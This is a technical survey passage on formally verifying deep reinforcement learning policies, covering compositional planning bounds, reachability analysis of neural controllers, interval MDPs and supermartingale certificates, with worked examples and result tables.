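Long tasks are harder for both deep RL and these bounds. *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees* (Delgrange, Avni and colleagues, 2025) divides them into parts. It is the published version of the 2024 paper that supplied the previous section's bound for starting states. The method assumes a known map of connected rooms and unknown dynamics inside each room, with a simulator available. For example, a robot might deliver packages in a warehouse with moving forklifts, where the floor plan is easy to write down but the traffic is hard to model.

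For every exit direction, the agent learns a policy that leaves the room in that direction while avoiding danger. The training procedure, WAE-DQN, alternates improving the WAE-MDP's encoder and model with running DQN on the latent states. It trains the latent policy directly, so there is no original network to distil.

A planner then chooses an exit each time the agent enters a room. It uses a small MDP whose states are the doors through which the agent can enter. In this MDP, the probability of a successful move to the next room is the discounted value of the chosen policy in the current room. This works because discounts multiply. If the agent leaves one room after three steps and the next after another three, the total discount is γ³ · γ³ = γ⁶. The size of the planner's MDP depends on the map, not on the number of states in each room.

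The planner needs to track which door the agent entered through, because the policy for the right-hand exit might be safe from one door and lead into danger from another.

Delgrange and colleagues prove that the error bounds for the rooms carry over to the whole task:

|value in the environment − value computed by the planner| ≤ N · (L_I + K · average L_P) / (1 − γ)

N is the average length of a run, and L_I is the average error in predicting the latent state in which the agent enters a room. The theorem requires that training cover every state the combined controller visits. It guarantees that a suitable constant K exists but doesn't give its value, so an engineer cannot calculate the bound from the losses alone.

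The experiments used a grid world with rooms of 20 by 20 cells and an environment based on the video game Doom, where the agent sees camera images. In both, adversaries move around and attack the agent. DQN alone struggled to learn the full grid task with nine rooms, even with extra rewards to guide it. WAE-DQN learned four policies per environment, one for each direction, and the planner combined them. The table compares the discounted value computed on the model with the one measured in the environment:

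| Setting | Successful runs | Value in the model | Measured value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, 9 rooms, 1 life | 55% | 0.138 | 0.075 |
| Grid, 9 rooms, 3 lives | 70% | 0.434 | 0.010 |
| Grid, 25 rooms, 3 lives | 49% | 0.176 | 0.008 |
| Grid, 25 rooms, 5 lives | 57% | 0.346 | 0.008 |
| Grid, 49 rooms, 7 lives | 3% | 0.004 | 0.000006 |
| Doom, 8 adversaries | 89% | 0.242 | 0.234 |
| Doom, 14 adversaries | 78% | 0.165 | 0.167 |
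| Doom, 20 adversaries | 39% | 0.087 | 0.069 |

The model is accurate in Doom but overestimates the value in every grid setting, by a factor of 43 in the second row. The model predicts the discounted value, so its predictions should not be compared with the share of successful runs. Delgrange and colleagues nevertheless call the grid predictions consistent with the observations because the predictions lie between the measured value and that share.

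Much of the error may come from timing. If the model's success probability in the second row were correct, the model's value would correspond to arrival after about 48 steps, while the measured value corresponds to about 420 steps.

The bounds are uninformative in both environments. L_P ranges from 0.48 to 0.78 in the grid and from 0.32 to 0.48 in Doom, so the average gap within a room could be as large as 32 even for the best policy. Delgrange and colleagues point out that Doom has lower losses and better predictions, as the theory would suggest, but two environments are little evidence for a link.

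The experiments also go beyond what the theorem covers. The theorem treats each room as a separate MDP whose starting state depends only on the door, but in the experiments the adversaries move between rooms. The settings with more adversaries reuse models trained with fewer, even though adding adversaries changes the dynamics that L_P measures.

### World models that track their own errors

In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) calls current estimates of model error "conservative and often static". They assume a fixed data distribution or a fully explored state space, and a learning agent violates both assumptions. Suppose a delivery robot has trained mostly in the main corridor and then discovers a shortcut. The model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but its training data doesn't include the forklifts there. The model's average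 error over past data would not reveal this mistake.

The paper proposes updating error estimates while the agent learns and using them to set how far ahead the agent may plan with the model. A verifier would mark the shortcut as uncertified until the agent has collected enough data.

For unfamiliar situations, a large language model would write a new world model as a program for a model checker. The checker would test the program against the specification and return counterexamples, and the language model would revise the program. The paper sets out a research agenda and contains no experiments.

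Updating the estimates would make them more relevant, but not smaller. With LunarLander's L_P of 0.13, the bound on a plan's total error exceeds 0.5 after four steps. An agent that relied on its model only within this bound could hardly plan.

Longer steps could reduce the problem. In *Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models*, Huang, Freed and Choset (2026) learn models that predict the outcome of a skill, a short routine of, for example, 20 actions. They define bisimulation over skills instead of single actions, so two states need to match only in the available skills and each skill's expected reward and discounted outcome. They prove that combining skills into longer ones never requires a finer division of the states.

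Their experiments support this idea. For a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, the latent states for 20-step skills carried at most 56 bits of information but encoded the robot's position more accurately than the 121-bit states for five-step skills. The 20-step states contained less information about joint movements, which the skills control. On six navigation and manipulation tasks, the agent succeeded in 25% to 95% of attempts.

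With 20-step skills, a run of 200 steps needs only ten predictions. If the error per prediction stayed the same, N · L_P would be 20 times smaller. But this kind of equivalence compares states only at the end of a skill, so it can miss an unsafe state in the middle unless the reward reflects it. The latent states are also continuous, so model checkers for finite MDPs cannot be used. Huang and colleagues prove that their training objective yields an exact equivalence at its global optimum if the networks are expressive enough. This result does not bound the error of a trained network, which may be far from the optimum.

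## Computing reachable states when the dynamics are known

The finite models in the previous two sections came from data because the engineer did not know the dynamics. An engineer who knows the equations of motion and the weights of the policy network can instead compute an over-approximation, a set that contains every state the system can reach and possibly others. If this set contains no unsafe states, every run is safe. If it contains some, the result is inconclusive, because the system may never reach them.

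### Bounds for one network evaluation

The simplest way to bound a network's output over a region of inputs is interval arithmetic, which computes the lowest and highest possible value of each unit, layer by layer. Take a network with two ReLU units:

h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, −x), output = h₁ + h₂

The output is |x|, so for x between −1 and 1 it is at most 1. Interval arithmetic bounds h₁ and h₂ separately, each between 0 and 1, which gives an upper bound of 2 on the output. This bound is loose because it doesn't account for the fact that h₁ and h₂ cannot both be 1.

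Linear bounds keep part of this information. If the input z of a ReLU unit lies between l < 0 and u > 0, then

max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

and the unit's output is also at least 0 and at least z. In the example this gives h₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2 and h₂ ≤ (1 − x)/2. When we add the two bounds, x cancels and the output is at most 1, which is exact. But the bounds still allow an output of 1 at x = 0, where the true output is 0. In a deep network, such slack builds up from layer to layer.

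Splitting the input region reduces the slack. A ReLU unit is linear wherever its input does not change sign, so after a cut at x = 0 even interval arithmetic gives the correct maximum of 1. Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use splitting to find where a policy takes a given action. They add a layer whose output is negative if the network picks that action and positive if it does not. If the upper bound on this output over a box of states is negative, the network picks the action everywhere in the box, and if the lower bound is positive, it picks the action nowhere in the box. Otherwise the algorithm cuts the box in half along its longest side and checks each half, down to a chosen precision.

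In the worst case, the time splitting takes grows exponentially with the number of ReLU units. Their policy networks have 192 of these units, which allow up to 2¹⁹², or about 6 × 10⁵⁷, combinations of active and inactive units. A better algorithm is unlikely to avoid this in general because exact verification is NP-hard, which means a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly.

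One such problem is satisfiability, which asks whether some choice of true and false makes a formula like "(a or b or not c) and (not a or c or d)" true. We can turn any such formula into a network with one input between 0 and 1 for each variable. For the first clause, one ReLU unit computes min(1, a + b + (1 − c)). When the inputs are exactly 0 or 1, this is 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false. Another unit computes the penalty min(a, 1 − a), which is zero only if a is 0 or 1. The network outputs the sum of the clause values minus the sum of the penalties. With m clauses, the output can reach m only if the formula can be made true. Anyone who could always decide quickly whether the output stays below m could therefore solve satisfiability quickly.

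### Why single decisions are not enough

Marzari and colleagues point out that checks of single decisions leave out the environment. In the line example, the policy u = −2.2x passes a check that it pushes the point towards zero in every state. But each push overshoots zero by more than the previous one, so without noise the point moves from 0.8 to −0.96 and then to 1.15, which is unsafe.

A policy can also fail such a check and still be safe if it makes the bad decision only in states it never reaches. Proving anything about a run requires passing sets of states through the policy and the equations of motion in turn.

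### The line example, step by step

In the line example, the point starts with |x| ≤ 0.8, so the action u = −0.5x lies between −0.4 and 0.4. Naive interval arithmetic adds the largest values of x, u and w and gets 0.8 + 0.4 + 0.05 = 1.25. This is a false alarm about the unsafe set, which begins at 1, because the policy never pushes the point outwards when it is at 0.8. The error is called the dependency problem, and it arises because the calculation treats x and u as unrelated, although u is a function of x.

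Substituting the policy into the equation first gives x' = 0.5x + w, and the largest possible distance from zero then shrinks:

| Step | x and u treated as unrelated | Dependence kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 1.925 | 0.275 |
| 3 | 2.938 | 0.1875 |
| 4 | 4.456 | 0.14375 |

The goal set is |x| ≤ 0.15, so every run reaches it within four steps and stays well away from the unsafe set, even if an opponent chooses the noise within its bound.

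The calculation also proves safety for all time. After one step, the point is within 0.45 of zero and therefore still inside the starting set, so the same argument applies to every later step.

Splitting the starting set helps the naive method only for a while. If we cut the set into 16 pieces of width 0.1, the outermost piece, from 0.7 to 0.8, leads to an interval from 0.25 to 0.5 after one step, so the false alarm disappears. But at every step the naive method multiplies the width by 1.5 and adds 0.1 for the noise. After five steps the interval runs from −1.02 to 1.06, and the false alarm returns. The naive method never proves that the point reaches the goal.

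For a real network, linear bounds replace the exact formula, and a small loss of precision in them can decide whether the proof succeeds. Suppose the bounds imply that the action is always within 0.02 of −0.5x. The largest distance then becomes 0.5|x| + 0.07, and the proof takes seven steps instead of four. With an error of 0.03, the proof fails because the computed distance never falls below 0.16.

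### Longer runs and more dimensions

In two or more dimensions, the shape of the sets causes a further loss of precision. If a system rotates its two-dimensional state by 45° at each step, a square of starting states keeps its size, but a method that works only with squares aligned with the axes has to draw a larger one around it at each step. The side length of the enclosing square grows by a factor of √2 per step, or 32 over ten steps.

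Modern tools use more flexible shapes. A Taylor model, for example, describes the current state as a polynomial in the starting state plus an interval for the remaining error, so it tracks how the coordinates depend on each other. Such descriptions still lose precision. According to Marzari and colleagues, the over-approximation in a representative method based on linear bounds grows with the time horizon.

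Splitting can help here too, but the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, as it does for a grid.

### What current tools can verify

Developers of these tools compare them every year at ARCH, a workshop on verifying continuous systems. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe the latest round, in which four tools attempted 12 benchmarks. Each benchmark has a known differential equation and a neural network controller. In nearly all of them the controller acts at fixed intervals, and the tools usually have to bound the state between these moments too. The table shows the computing time for each successful proof by three of the tools:

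| Task | State variables | Time covered | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance from a braking car | 6 | 5 s | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | 4 | 1 s | not proved | 67 s | 825 s |
| Drive around an obstacle, standard RL | 4 | 6 s | 412 s | 135 s | not proved |
| Drive around an obstacle, robust RL | 4 | 6 s | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
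| Bring a quadrotor to a set altitude | 12 | 5 s | 33 s | 3,466 s | not proved |
| Limit the speed of a docking spacecraft | 4 | 40 s | not proved | no result | not proved |

The quadrotor is the largest system that any tool verified, but only six of its 12 variables are uncertain at the start. CROWN-Reach needed 1,024 boxes to verify it. JuliaReach succeeded only after its developers shrank each uncertain variable's range to a hundredth of the original, leaving one part in 10¹² of the starting volume.

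The number of variables is a poor guide to difficulty. Docking has only four variables, and simulated runs look stable, but CORA's computed set "explodes over time". Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the safety condition, in which the speed limit depends nonlinearly on distance. Their CartPole benchmark also has four variables, but the controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so a 10-second run contains 500 decisions. CORA verified it only for a starting set with each side cut to 40% of its original length, or about 2.6% of the original volume, and no other tool verified it.

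Most of the controllers learned by imitating other controllers. Reinforcement learning produced only those for docking and driving around the obstacle. For the driving task, training on whole sets of states instead of single points made CORA's proof about 180 times faster. Training with verification in mind may therefore help as much as a better verifier. All the networks are small, with at most about a thousand neurons and five hidden layers.

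It is often much easier to show that a controller fails, because one bad run is enough. Three tools needed at most seven seconds to show that the controller of a 12-variable airplane model fails. They also showed this for the "more robust" double pendulum controller, which had to meet a stricter condition than the "less robust" one.

The fourth tool, immrax, assumes that the controller reacts continuously. On the single pendulum benchmark, it found a violation, while the other three tools proved that the sampled controller meets the requirement. A proof applies only to the model as written, including the controller's timing.

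### Intervals of transition probability

Set propagation assumes the worst possible noise, however unlikely it is. This is too pessimistic when failures are possible but rare, and it does not work for normally distributed noise, which is unbounded. For such systems, engineers divide the states into cells and compute the probabilities of moving between them.

The probability of entering a given next cell usually depends on the system's position in the current cell. An interval MDP, as *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) defines it, therefore has a lower and an upper bound for each transition probability instead of an exact value. For the line example's cell from 0.25 to 0.35, the probability of reaching the goal at the next step is between 25% and 75%. The interval is correct for every position in the cell, unlike the learned model's single value of 50%.

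To compute a guaranteed success probability, one assumes that an opponent picks the worst probabilities within the intervals at every step. From the cell between 0.15 and 0.25, the point reaches the goal with a probability of at least 75% and otherwise stays in the cell. The worst-case probability V of ever arriving satisfies

V = 0.75 + 0.25V

so V = 1. From the cell between 0.25 and 0.35, the point enters either the goal or this cell, and from cells farther out it always moves to a cell closer in. The interval MDP therefore proves that the point reaches the goal with probability 1 from every start, which is the true value.

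The result is less precise when there is a deadline. From the cell between 0.25 and 0.35, the guaranteed probability of arriving within two steps is 0.25 + 0.75 · 0.75 ≈ 0.81, while the true probability is at least 0.98. The gap arises because the model does not record where in a cell the point has landed, so the opponent can choose the worst position again at each step.

*Beyond Interval MDPs* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2025) gives a general way to compute the intervals when the noise distribution is known. The method divides the noise into pieces and computes the states the system can reach from a cell under each piece. The lower bound for a target cell is the total probability of the pieces that lead only into that cell. The upper bound also counts pieces that might lead into it. With five equal pieces, the interval for reaching the goal in the example is 20% to 80% instead of 25% to 75%,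 and more pieces would tighten it. If the distribution is unknown, the intervals can be built from sampled trajectories, as in *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026), but the result then holds only with a stated confidence.

Giving each cell its own probability interval can also lose information about how the cells' probabilities are related. In an example by Gracia and Lahijanian, the system enters one of two particular cells with a probability of at least one fifth. But the lower bound for each cell is 0, so the opponent can set both probabilities to 0. They instead assign the probability of one fifth to the pair and let the opponent choose only which of the two cells the system enters. They prove that such models give tighter guarantees than interval MDPs for the same division of states and noise.

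### Bacci and Parker: policies with faulty actuators

Bacci and Parker (2020) apply finite abstractions to deep RL policies. They assume known, deterministic dynamics and a deterministic policy. Randomness comes from actuator faults. In their experiments, an action runs twice in one time step with probability 0.2.

Their algorithm, MOSAIC, starts from boxes of initial states and works forwards:

1. It splits each box into regions where the network picks a single action.
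2. For each region, it uses interval arithmetic to compute one box of next states for normal execution and one for the fault.
3. It gives these boxes probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and repeats the process until the time limit or until a box touches the failure set.

A run could be in any region of a box, so the finite model lets an opponent choose the region. The largest failure probability the opponent can achieve is an upper bound on the true failure probability. Because the chance of a fault is the same in every state, this model needs no probability intervals. If the bound for a starting box is too high, MOSAIC can split the box into smaller ones and recompute that part of the model.

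Bacci and Parker tested the method on a pendulum with two state variables and a cart-pole system with four. Both policies were networks with three layers of 64 units, trained with DQN. The bounds cover only seven time steps. For the pendulum, the model had about 160,000 states at first and 225,000 after 50 refinements, and the calculation took about 50 minutes. The cart-pole model had up to 75,000 states and took about 30 minutes.

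The paper maps the bound on failure probability across starting states instead of reporting a single value. For the pendulum, the bound is 0 in a large region, so no combination of faults can cause a failure from there within seven steps. Refinement enlarged this region. For cart-pole, the bounds are close to 0 over much of the starting set. But seven steps cover only 0.14 seconds if each step lasts the usual 0.02 seconds. A balanced pole hardly has time to fall in that period, so the low bounds are weak evidence that the policy can keep it up.

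### Policies that choose at random

Many deep RL methods produce policies that choose actions at random, with probabilities that vary from state to state. A box of states therefore needs an interval for each action's probability. Bacci and Parker (2022) extend their approach to this case in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The network computes a score for each action, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. An optimisation program finds each action's lowest and highest scores in a box, using a binary variable to represent each ReLU unit.

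Bounding the scores separately causes another dependency problem. If two actions each have a score between 0 and 1, the probability of the first action seems to range from 27% to 73%. But if the two scores are always equal, the true probability is always 50%. The algorithm therefore keeps splitting boxes until the intervals are narrower than a chosen limit.

Bacci and Parker also compared boxes with octagons, which have diagonal sides as well. The environments were deterministic, and in most cases the horizon was the longest they could check within three hours. This table shows some of the upper bounds on the failure probability:

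| Task | Steps | Boxes | Octagons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a ball bouncing, large starting set | 20 | 0.63 | 0 |
| The same, without merging states | 20 | 0.006 | 0 |
| Avoid hitting the car ahead, wide intervals | 7 | 0.62 | 0.12 |
| The same, narrower intervals, without merging | 7 | 0.040 | 0.031 |
| Keep a pendulum upright | 6 | 0.057 | timed out |

"Merging" is a shortcut that replaces a set of states with a larger set that already contains it. For the ball, changing the shape of the sets lowered the upper bound on the failure probability from 0.63 to 0 for the same policy, so the entire 0.63 came from the original shape. More general shapes did not always help. On the car task, polygons with specially chosen sides often gave worse bounds than octagons. The method gives no lower bound on the failure probability, so one cannot tell from a result of 0.031 whether the policy ever fails.

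### Learning with partial knowledge of the dynamics

The methods so far need the full equations. Lavaei, Somenzi and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Controller Synthesis for Continuous-Space MDPs via Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, need only a bound H on how fast the probability density of the next state changes with the current state. The agent sees only which cell of a grid it is in, and learns with ordinary Q-learning. For any fixed policy on the grid, the probability of completing the task within T steps differs between the real system and the finite model by at most

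ε = T · δ · H · L

where δ is the size of the largest cell and L is the volume of the region that the task concerns. The optimal policy of the finite model is within 2ε of the true optimum, and Q-learning converges to this policy.

In one experiment, the agent had to keep a room between 19 and 21 °C for ten steps. With cells of 0.01 °C, the error bound ε was 0.25. The best success probability on the finite model was 0.975, which guarantees only about 0.73 for the real room. With cells of 0.05 °C, ε was 1.23, too large to guarantee any positive probability of success. Reducing ε to 0.01 would take about 5,000 cells for this single variable. The bound was tighter for road traffic control, where ε was 0.016 with cells of size 0.01.

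The guarantee also requires Q-learning to have converged, which a finite training run does not ensure. The smoothness condition can fail in simple systems such as the line example, where the density of the uniform noise jumps from 10 to 0 at its edges, so no finite H exists. Lavaei and colleagues also trained a controller for a car with seven state variables, but they used a deep RL method for which they had no convergence guarantee.

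Kazemi and Soudjani (2020), in *Formal Policy Synthesis for Continuous-Space Systems via Reinforcement Learning*, use neither the grid nor the smoothness bound. They translate an LTL task into a set of accepting states that a successful run visits infinitely often. On each visit, the run ends in success with a small probability 1 − ζ. A successful run therefore eventually ends in success, but a failing run may also end in success during its few visits. If failing runs make at most B visits on average, the error is at most (1 − ζ)B. For ζ = 0.999 and B = 10, that is 0.01. B must be finite, which is guaranteed in finite MDPs but not in continuous ones.

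The agent obtains a lower bound on the probability of success by learning how likely the opposite of the task is. The learned bound was 0.953 for a cart that had to reach a target position while balancing a pole, and 0.981 for steering a boat with six state variables across a river. These numbers are estimates rather than proofs, because they come from a neural network with no error bound. Kazemi and Soudjani checked them with 50,000 simulated runs of each task. About 1% of the cart-pole runs failed and none of the boat runs did, which is consistent with the estimates.

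The cart-pole task also requires the pole to stay up forever. Under normally distributed noise, the probability of this is 0 for every policy, so the estimate of 0.953 makes sense only for runs of limited length, such as the 500-step training episodes.

### Required knowledge and size of system

The approaches differ in what they require and in the largest system to which researchers have applied them:

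| Approach | What must be known | What it proves | Largest number of state variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set propagation (ARCH tools) | Equations of motion and bounds on any noise | Every run meets the requirement for a fixed time | 12 |
| Bacci and Parker, 2020 | Equations of motion and fault probabilities | An upper bound on failure within 7 steps | 4 |
| Bacci and Parker, 2022 | Equations of motion | An upper bound on failure within 6 to 20 steps | 4 |
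| Lavaei and colleagues | The smoothness bound H | Near-optimal success within a deadline, once Q-learning has converged | 1 (7 without a guarantee) |
| Kazemi and Soudjani | That failing runs make finitely many visits on average | Convergence to the optimal success probability as ζ approaches 1, if learning is exact | 6 (learned estimates only) |

These figures come from different tasks and computers, so they show only roughly how far each approach scales. The time horizon limits most of these proofs as much as the number of variables does. Certificate functions avoid the time-horizon limit because they replace step-by-step propagation with a single-step condition that must hold throughout the relevant region.

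## Certificate functions that prove a policy reaches its goal

A certificate function assigns a number to every state. If this number changes in the right way over a single step from every relevant state, a property holds for runs of any length. The oldest example is the Lyapunov function, which control engineers use to prove stability. It is positive away from a target point and falls at every step, so the system settles towards the target. A barrier function proves safety. It is low on the starting states and high on the unsafe ones, and it never rises along a run, so no run from a starting state can reach an unsafe one.

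In the line example, the distance from zero can be used to prove both safety and reaching the goal. Since |x'| ≤ 0.5|x| + 0.05, the distance falls by at least 0.025 per step outside the goal set, whatever the noise. It is at most 0.8 at the start, so it never reaches 1, and it drops to 0.15 within 26 steps. Computing the reachable sets gave a tighter limit of four steps.

Many noisy systems have no certificate function that decreases at every step, because a random disturbance can always move the state in the wrong direction. A certificate for these systems can only decrease on average.

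### Reach-avoid supermartingales

Žikelić and colleagues introduced a certificate of this kind for safe reachability, the reach-avoid supermartingale. For a target probability p below 1, it is a continuous function V with four properties:

- V(x) ≥ 0 in every state.
- V(x) ≤ 1 in every starting state.
- V(x) ≥ 1/(1 − p) in every unsafe state.
- There is an ε > 0 such that E[V(x')] ≤ V(x) − ε in every state outside the goal set where V(x) ≤ 1/(1 − p).

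If such a function exists, the policy reaches the goal safely with probability at least p from every starting state. The proof resembles an argument about a gambler who starts with €1, plays only unfavourable games and cannot go into debt. The gambler reaches €10 with probability at most 1/10. If the probability were higher, a gambler who stopped at €10 would have more than €1 on average, which is impossible in unfavourable games. In the proof, V corresponds to the gambler's wealth. For p = 0.9, V starts at 1 or less and must reach 10 before the system can enter the unsafe set. Because V falls on average, it reaches 10 with probability at most 0.1.

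This argument excludes most unsafe runs, but a run could still avoid both the goal and the unsafe set forever. The constant ε rules this out. V starts at 1 or less, loses at least ε per step on average and cannot become negative, so the average time until either the run reaches the goal or V reaches 1/(1 − p) is at most 1/ε steps. One of these therefore happens with probability 1. V reaches 1/(1 − p) with probability at most 1 − p, so the run reaches the goal safely with probability at least p. None of the four conditions involves time, so the result has no time limit.

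If there is no goal set and ε = 0, the conditions reduce to those of a stochastic barrier function, which proves only safety. If there is no unsafe set, they reduce to those of a ranking supermartingale, which proves arrival with probability 1. When there is an unsafe set, p cannot equal 1 because 1/(1 − p) would be infinite.

### Three certificates for one policy

In the line example, let d = |x| be the distance from zero. The function d/0.8 is at most 1 on the starting states and at least 1.25 on the unsafe ones. Outside the goal set, its average next value is half its current value, so it also satisfies the last condition. Solving 1/(1 − p) = 1.25 gives p = 0.2.

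The eighth power of this function is still at most 1 on the starting states but at least 1.25⁸ = 5.96 on the unsafe ones, which gives p = 0.83. A third option keeps d/0.8 up to a distance of 0.8, then rises in a straight line to 100 at a distance of 1. From anywhere in this steep part, the next position is within 0.55 of zero, so the function still falls.

| Certificate | Value where the unsafe set begins | p | Smallest average fall, ε | Bound on average run time, 1/ε |
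|---|---|---|---|---|
| d/0.8 | 1.25 | 0.2 | 0.094 | 11 steps |
| (d/0.8)⁸ | 5.96 | 0.83 | 0.0000015 | 680,000 steps |
| d/0.8 with a steep edge | 100 | 0.99 | 0.094 | 11 steps |

The policy is the same in every row, and it always succeeds within four steps. A low p can therefore come from a poor certificate rather than a poor policy. The eighth power gives a better probability than d/0.8 but a far worse bound on time, because it is almost flat near the goal.

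As a supermartingale, the function d/0.8 proves only p = 0.2. The Lyapunov argument proved that every run succeeds using the same distance, because it used the fact that the distance falls at every step. The supermartingale conditions use only the average, and some system with the same average would fail far more often.

### Training and checking a certificate

For most systems nobody can guess a suitable function. Older methods search among polynomials, which limits them to polynomial dynamics. Žikelić and colleagues represent the certificate as a neural network and find it in a loop between a learner and a verifier:

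1. The learner trains a policy with PPO, using a reward of 1 in goal states and −1 in unsafe states.
2. It trains the certificate network on sampled states. The loss measures how far the network violates the conditions and penalises steep networks. The output layer keeps V from becoming negative.
3. The verifier checks the conditions over the whole state space.
4. If the check succeeds, the loop ends with a proof. Otherwise, the verifier adds the states where it failed to the training data and refines its grid, and the learner retrains both networks.

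The verifier tests the conditions on starting and unsafe states by bounding the certificate network's output over small cells. The condition that V falls on average is harder to test because it involves both networks, the dynamics and the noise. The verifier divides the range of the noise into pieces, computes an upper bound on V for each piece and weights that bound by the piece's probability. It does this only at grid points, so the condition must hold there with enough margin to cover the states in between.

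The margin comes from Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a function can change. Let L_V, L_π and L_f be the constants of the certificate, the policy and the dynamics, and let every state be within a distance τ of a grid point. Moving from the grid point to the state changes the action by at most L_π · τ, the next state by at most L_f · (1 + L_π) · τ, and the next value of V by at most L_V times that. The current value V(x) changes by at most L_V · τ. The verifier therefore requires, at each relevant grid point,

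E[V(x')] < V(x) − τ · K, where K = L_V · (L_f · (L_π + 1) + 1)

If all these points pass, V falls on average in every state where it has to.

For d/0.8 in the line example, L_V = 1.25, L_π = 0.5 and L_f = 1, so K = 3.125. The smallest average fall is 0.094, so τ must be below 0.03, and about 30 grid points are enough. The formula is somewhat pessimistic because it allows the next position to change 1.5 times as fast as the current one. The true factor is 0.5, since the policy pulls back towards zero.

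Checking the eighth power takes about 70 million points. Its slope reaches 48 at the edge of the unsafe set, and the margin applies this slope everywhere, including near the goal, where V falls by only 0.0000015. A certificate must therefore be easy to check as well as valid, so the training loss penalises steep networks.

### Published results and the cost of more dimensions

Žikelić and colleagues tested the loop on three tasks with a limit of three hours. They compared it with an extension of an earlier method that first trains a certificate for arrival alone and then works out what this certificate implies about safety. The table shows the highest p that each method could prove:

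| Task | Reach-avoid supermartingale | Certificate trained for arrival alone |
|---|---|---|
| Linear system with limited control | 93.3% | 83.4% |
| Inverted pendulum | 92.1% | 47.9% |
| Avoiding two obstacles | 90.4% | no proof |

In another experiment, they started from policies with only a fifth of the usual PPO training. When they kept these policies fixed and trained only the certificate, the loop found no proof for any task. When the learner could also change the policy, the loop proved 96.7% for the linear system and 80.9% for obstacle avoidance, but nothing for the pendulum. The guarantee thus often applies to a repaired policy rather than the one RL produced. The 96.7% is also higher than the 93.3% proved after full PPO training, which suggests that these figures depend heavily on chance in the certificate search.

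All three tasks have two state variables. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of variables. More variables also tend to require a finer grid along each one, because the distance between a state and its grid point adds up over all coordinates.

The method needs a formula for the dynamics, their Lipschitz constant and the distribution of the noise. A certificate is valid only for the dynamics that the verifier used. *VeRecycle* (2025) studies how to reclaim guarantees when the dynamics change.

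### Why probabilities near 1 need logarithms

The value that V must reach on the unsafe set, 1/(1 − p), is 10 for p = 0.9 and a million for p = 0.999999. Since V is at most 1 on the starting states, it must rise by nearly a million over the distance between the two sets. Its Lipschitz constant is therefore at least

(1/(1 − p) − 1) / (distance between starting and unsafe states)

In the line example this distance is 0.2, so any certificate for p = 0.999999 has a slope of about 5 million somewhere. The margin then requires more than 10 million grid points.

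Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, train a network to represent the logarithm of the certificate. This network must be at most 0 on the starting states and at least log(1/(1 − p)) on the unsafe ones, which is only 13.8 for p = 0.999999. The minimum slope in the line example drops from 5 million to 69. The condition on the average fall becomes

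log E[exp(V(x'))] ≤ V(x) − ε

This is somewhat stricter than requiring V itself to fall on average, because the exponential gives more weight to rare high values. Badings and colleagues found that the smaller range matters more in practice.

Because of the logarithm, a fixed margin for V also corresponds to a fixed percentage of the original certificate, so the certificate needs to fall only slightly where it is small, as it is near the goal. In a numerical example for p = 0.9999, Badings and colleagues show that this allows a grid more than 60 times coarser in each dimension.

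The gain is even larger for the eighth power in the line example. Its logarithm is 8 · log(d/0.8), which we can hold constant within 0.1 of zero to keep the slope finite. About 60 grid points are then enough, down from 70 million. Replacing the 8 with 62 raises p to 0.999999 and requires about 90 points.

Badings and colleagues also compute tighter Lipschitz constants. The usual method multiplies together the largest amplification in each layer, as if every layer reached its worst case at once. They instead weight each unit by how strongly it can affect the network's output, and use the fact that a ReLU unit's output is half its input plus half the input's absolute value. In a small example with two hidden units, the usual bound is 10 and theirs is 4, which is the true constant.

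Their verifier refines the grid only where a finer grid could help. If a grid point fails only because of the margin, the verifier divides the surrounding cell. If the certificate violates a condition at the point itself, refinement cannot help, so the verifier sends the point to the learner. With these changes, Badings and colleagues consistently verified reach-avoid probabilities as high as 99.9999%.

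### Composing certificates

A single certificate can also fail because the task is too long. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023) divides such tasks into shorter ones. In its test environment, an agent has to cross a square of nine rooms from one corner room to the opposite one without touching the walls. The policy that PPO learned for the whole task sometimes hit a wall, and the learner–verifier loop could not produce a proof.

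The compositional algorithm builds a graph whose nodes are small regions in the centres of the rooms. For each connection, it trains a policy and a certificate and searches for the highest probability p it can prove. The goal region of one policy is the starting region of the next, and each certificate covers every state in its starting region, so the probabilities multiply along a route. The algorithm keeps the best route to each region and skips connections from regions it can't reach with a high enough probability.

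The best route combined three policies with proven probabilities of 72.3%, 61.5% and 74.5%, which multiply to about 33%. The composed policy never touched a wall in simulation, so the true probability is probably much higher. Small weaknesses in the certificates compound, so proving 99% for a three-part route requires about 99.7% for each part. The 33% is a concrete lower bound, given the equations of motion, whereas the error bound of Delgrange and colleagues for separate rooms contains an unknown constant.

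The same paper tightens the basic bound. Suppose V is at least λ on the unsafe set and shrinks on average by a factor q < 1 at each step outside the goal. If the system needs at least N steps to get from a starting state to an unsafe one, the probability of failure is at most

q^N / λ

instead of 1/λ. The paper calculates N by dividing the rise in V, which is λ − 1, by the largest change in V that one step can cause. With q = 0.99, a largest step of 0.1 and a slope of 5, the proven probability for λ = 100 increases from 99% to 99.87%.

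This example exaggerates the benefit for the nine rooms. A function with a slope of at most 5 needs a distance of about 20 to rise from 1 to 100, but the environment measures only 3 by 3. The improvement is worthwhile only if the unsafe set is many steps away. At ten steps and q = 0.99, it reduces the bound on failure by about 10%. In the line example, one step can be longer than the distance of 0.2 between the starting and unsafe sets, so N = 0 and the bound stays the same.

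### Other conditions for the same property

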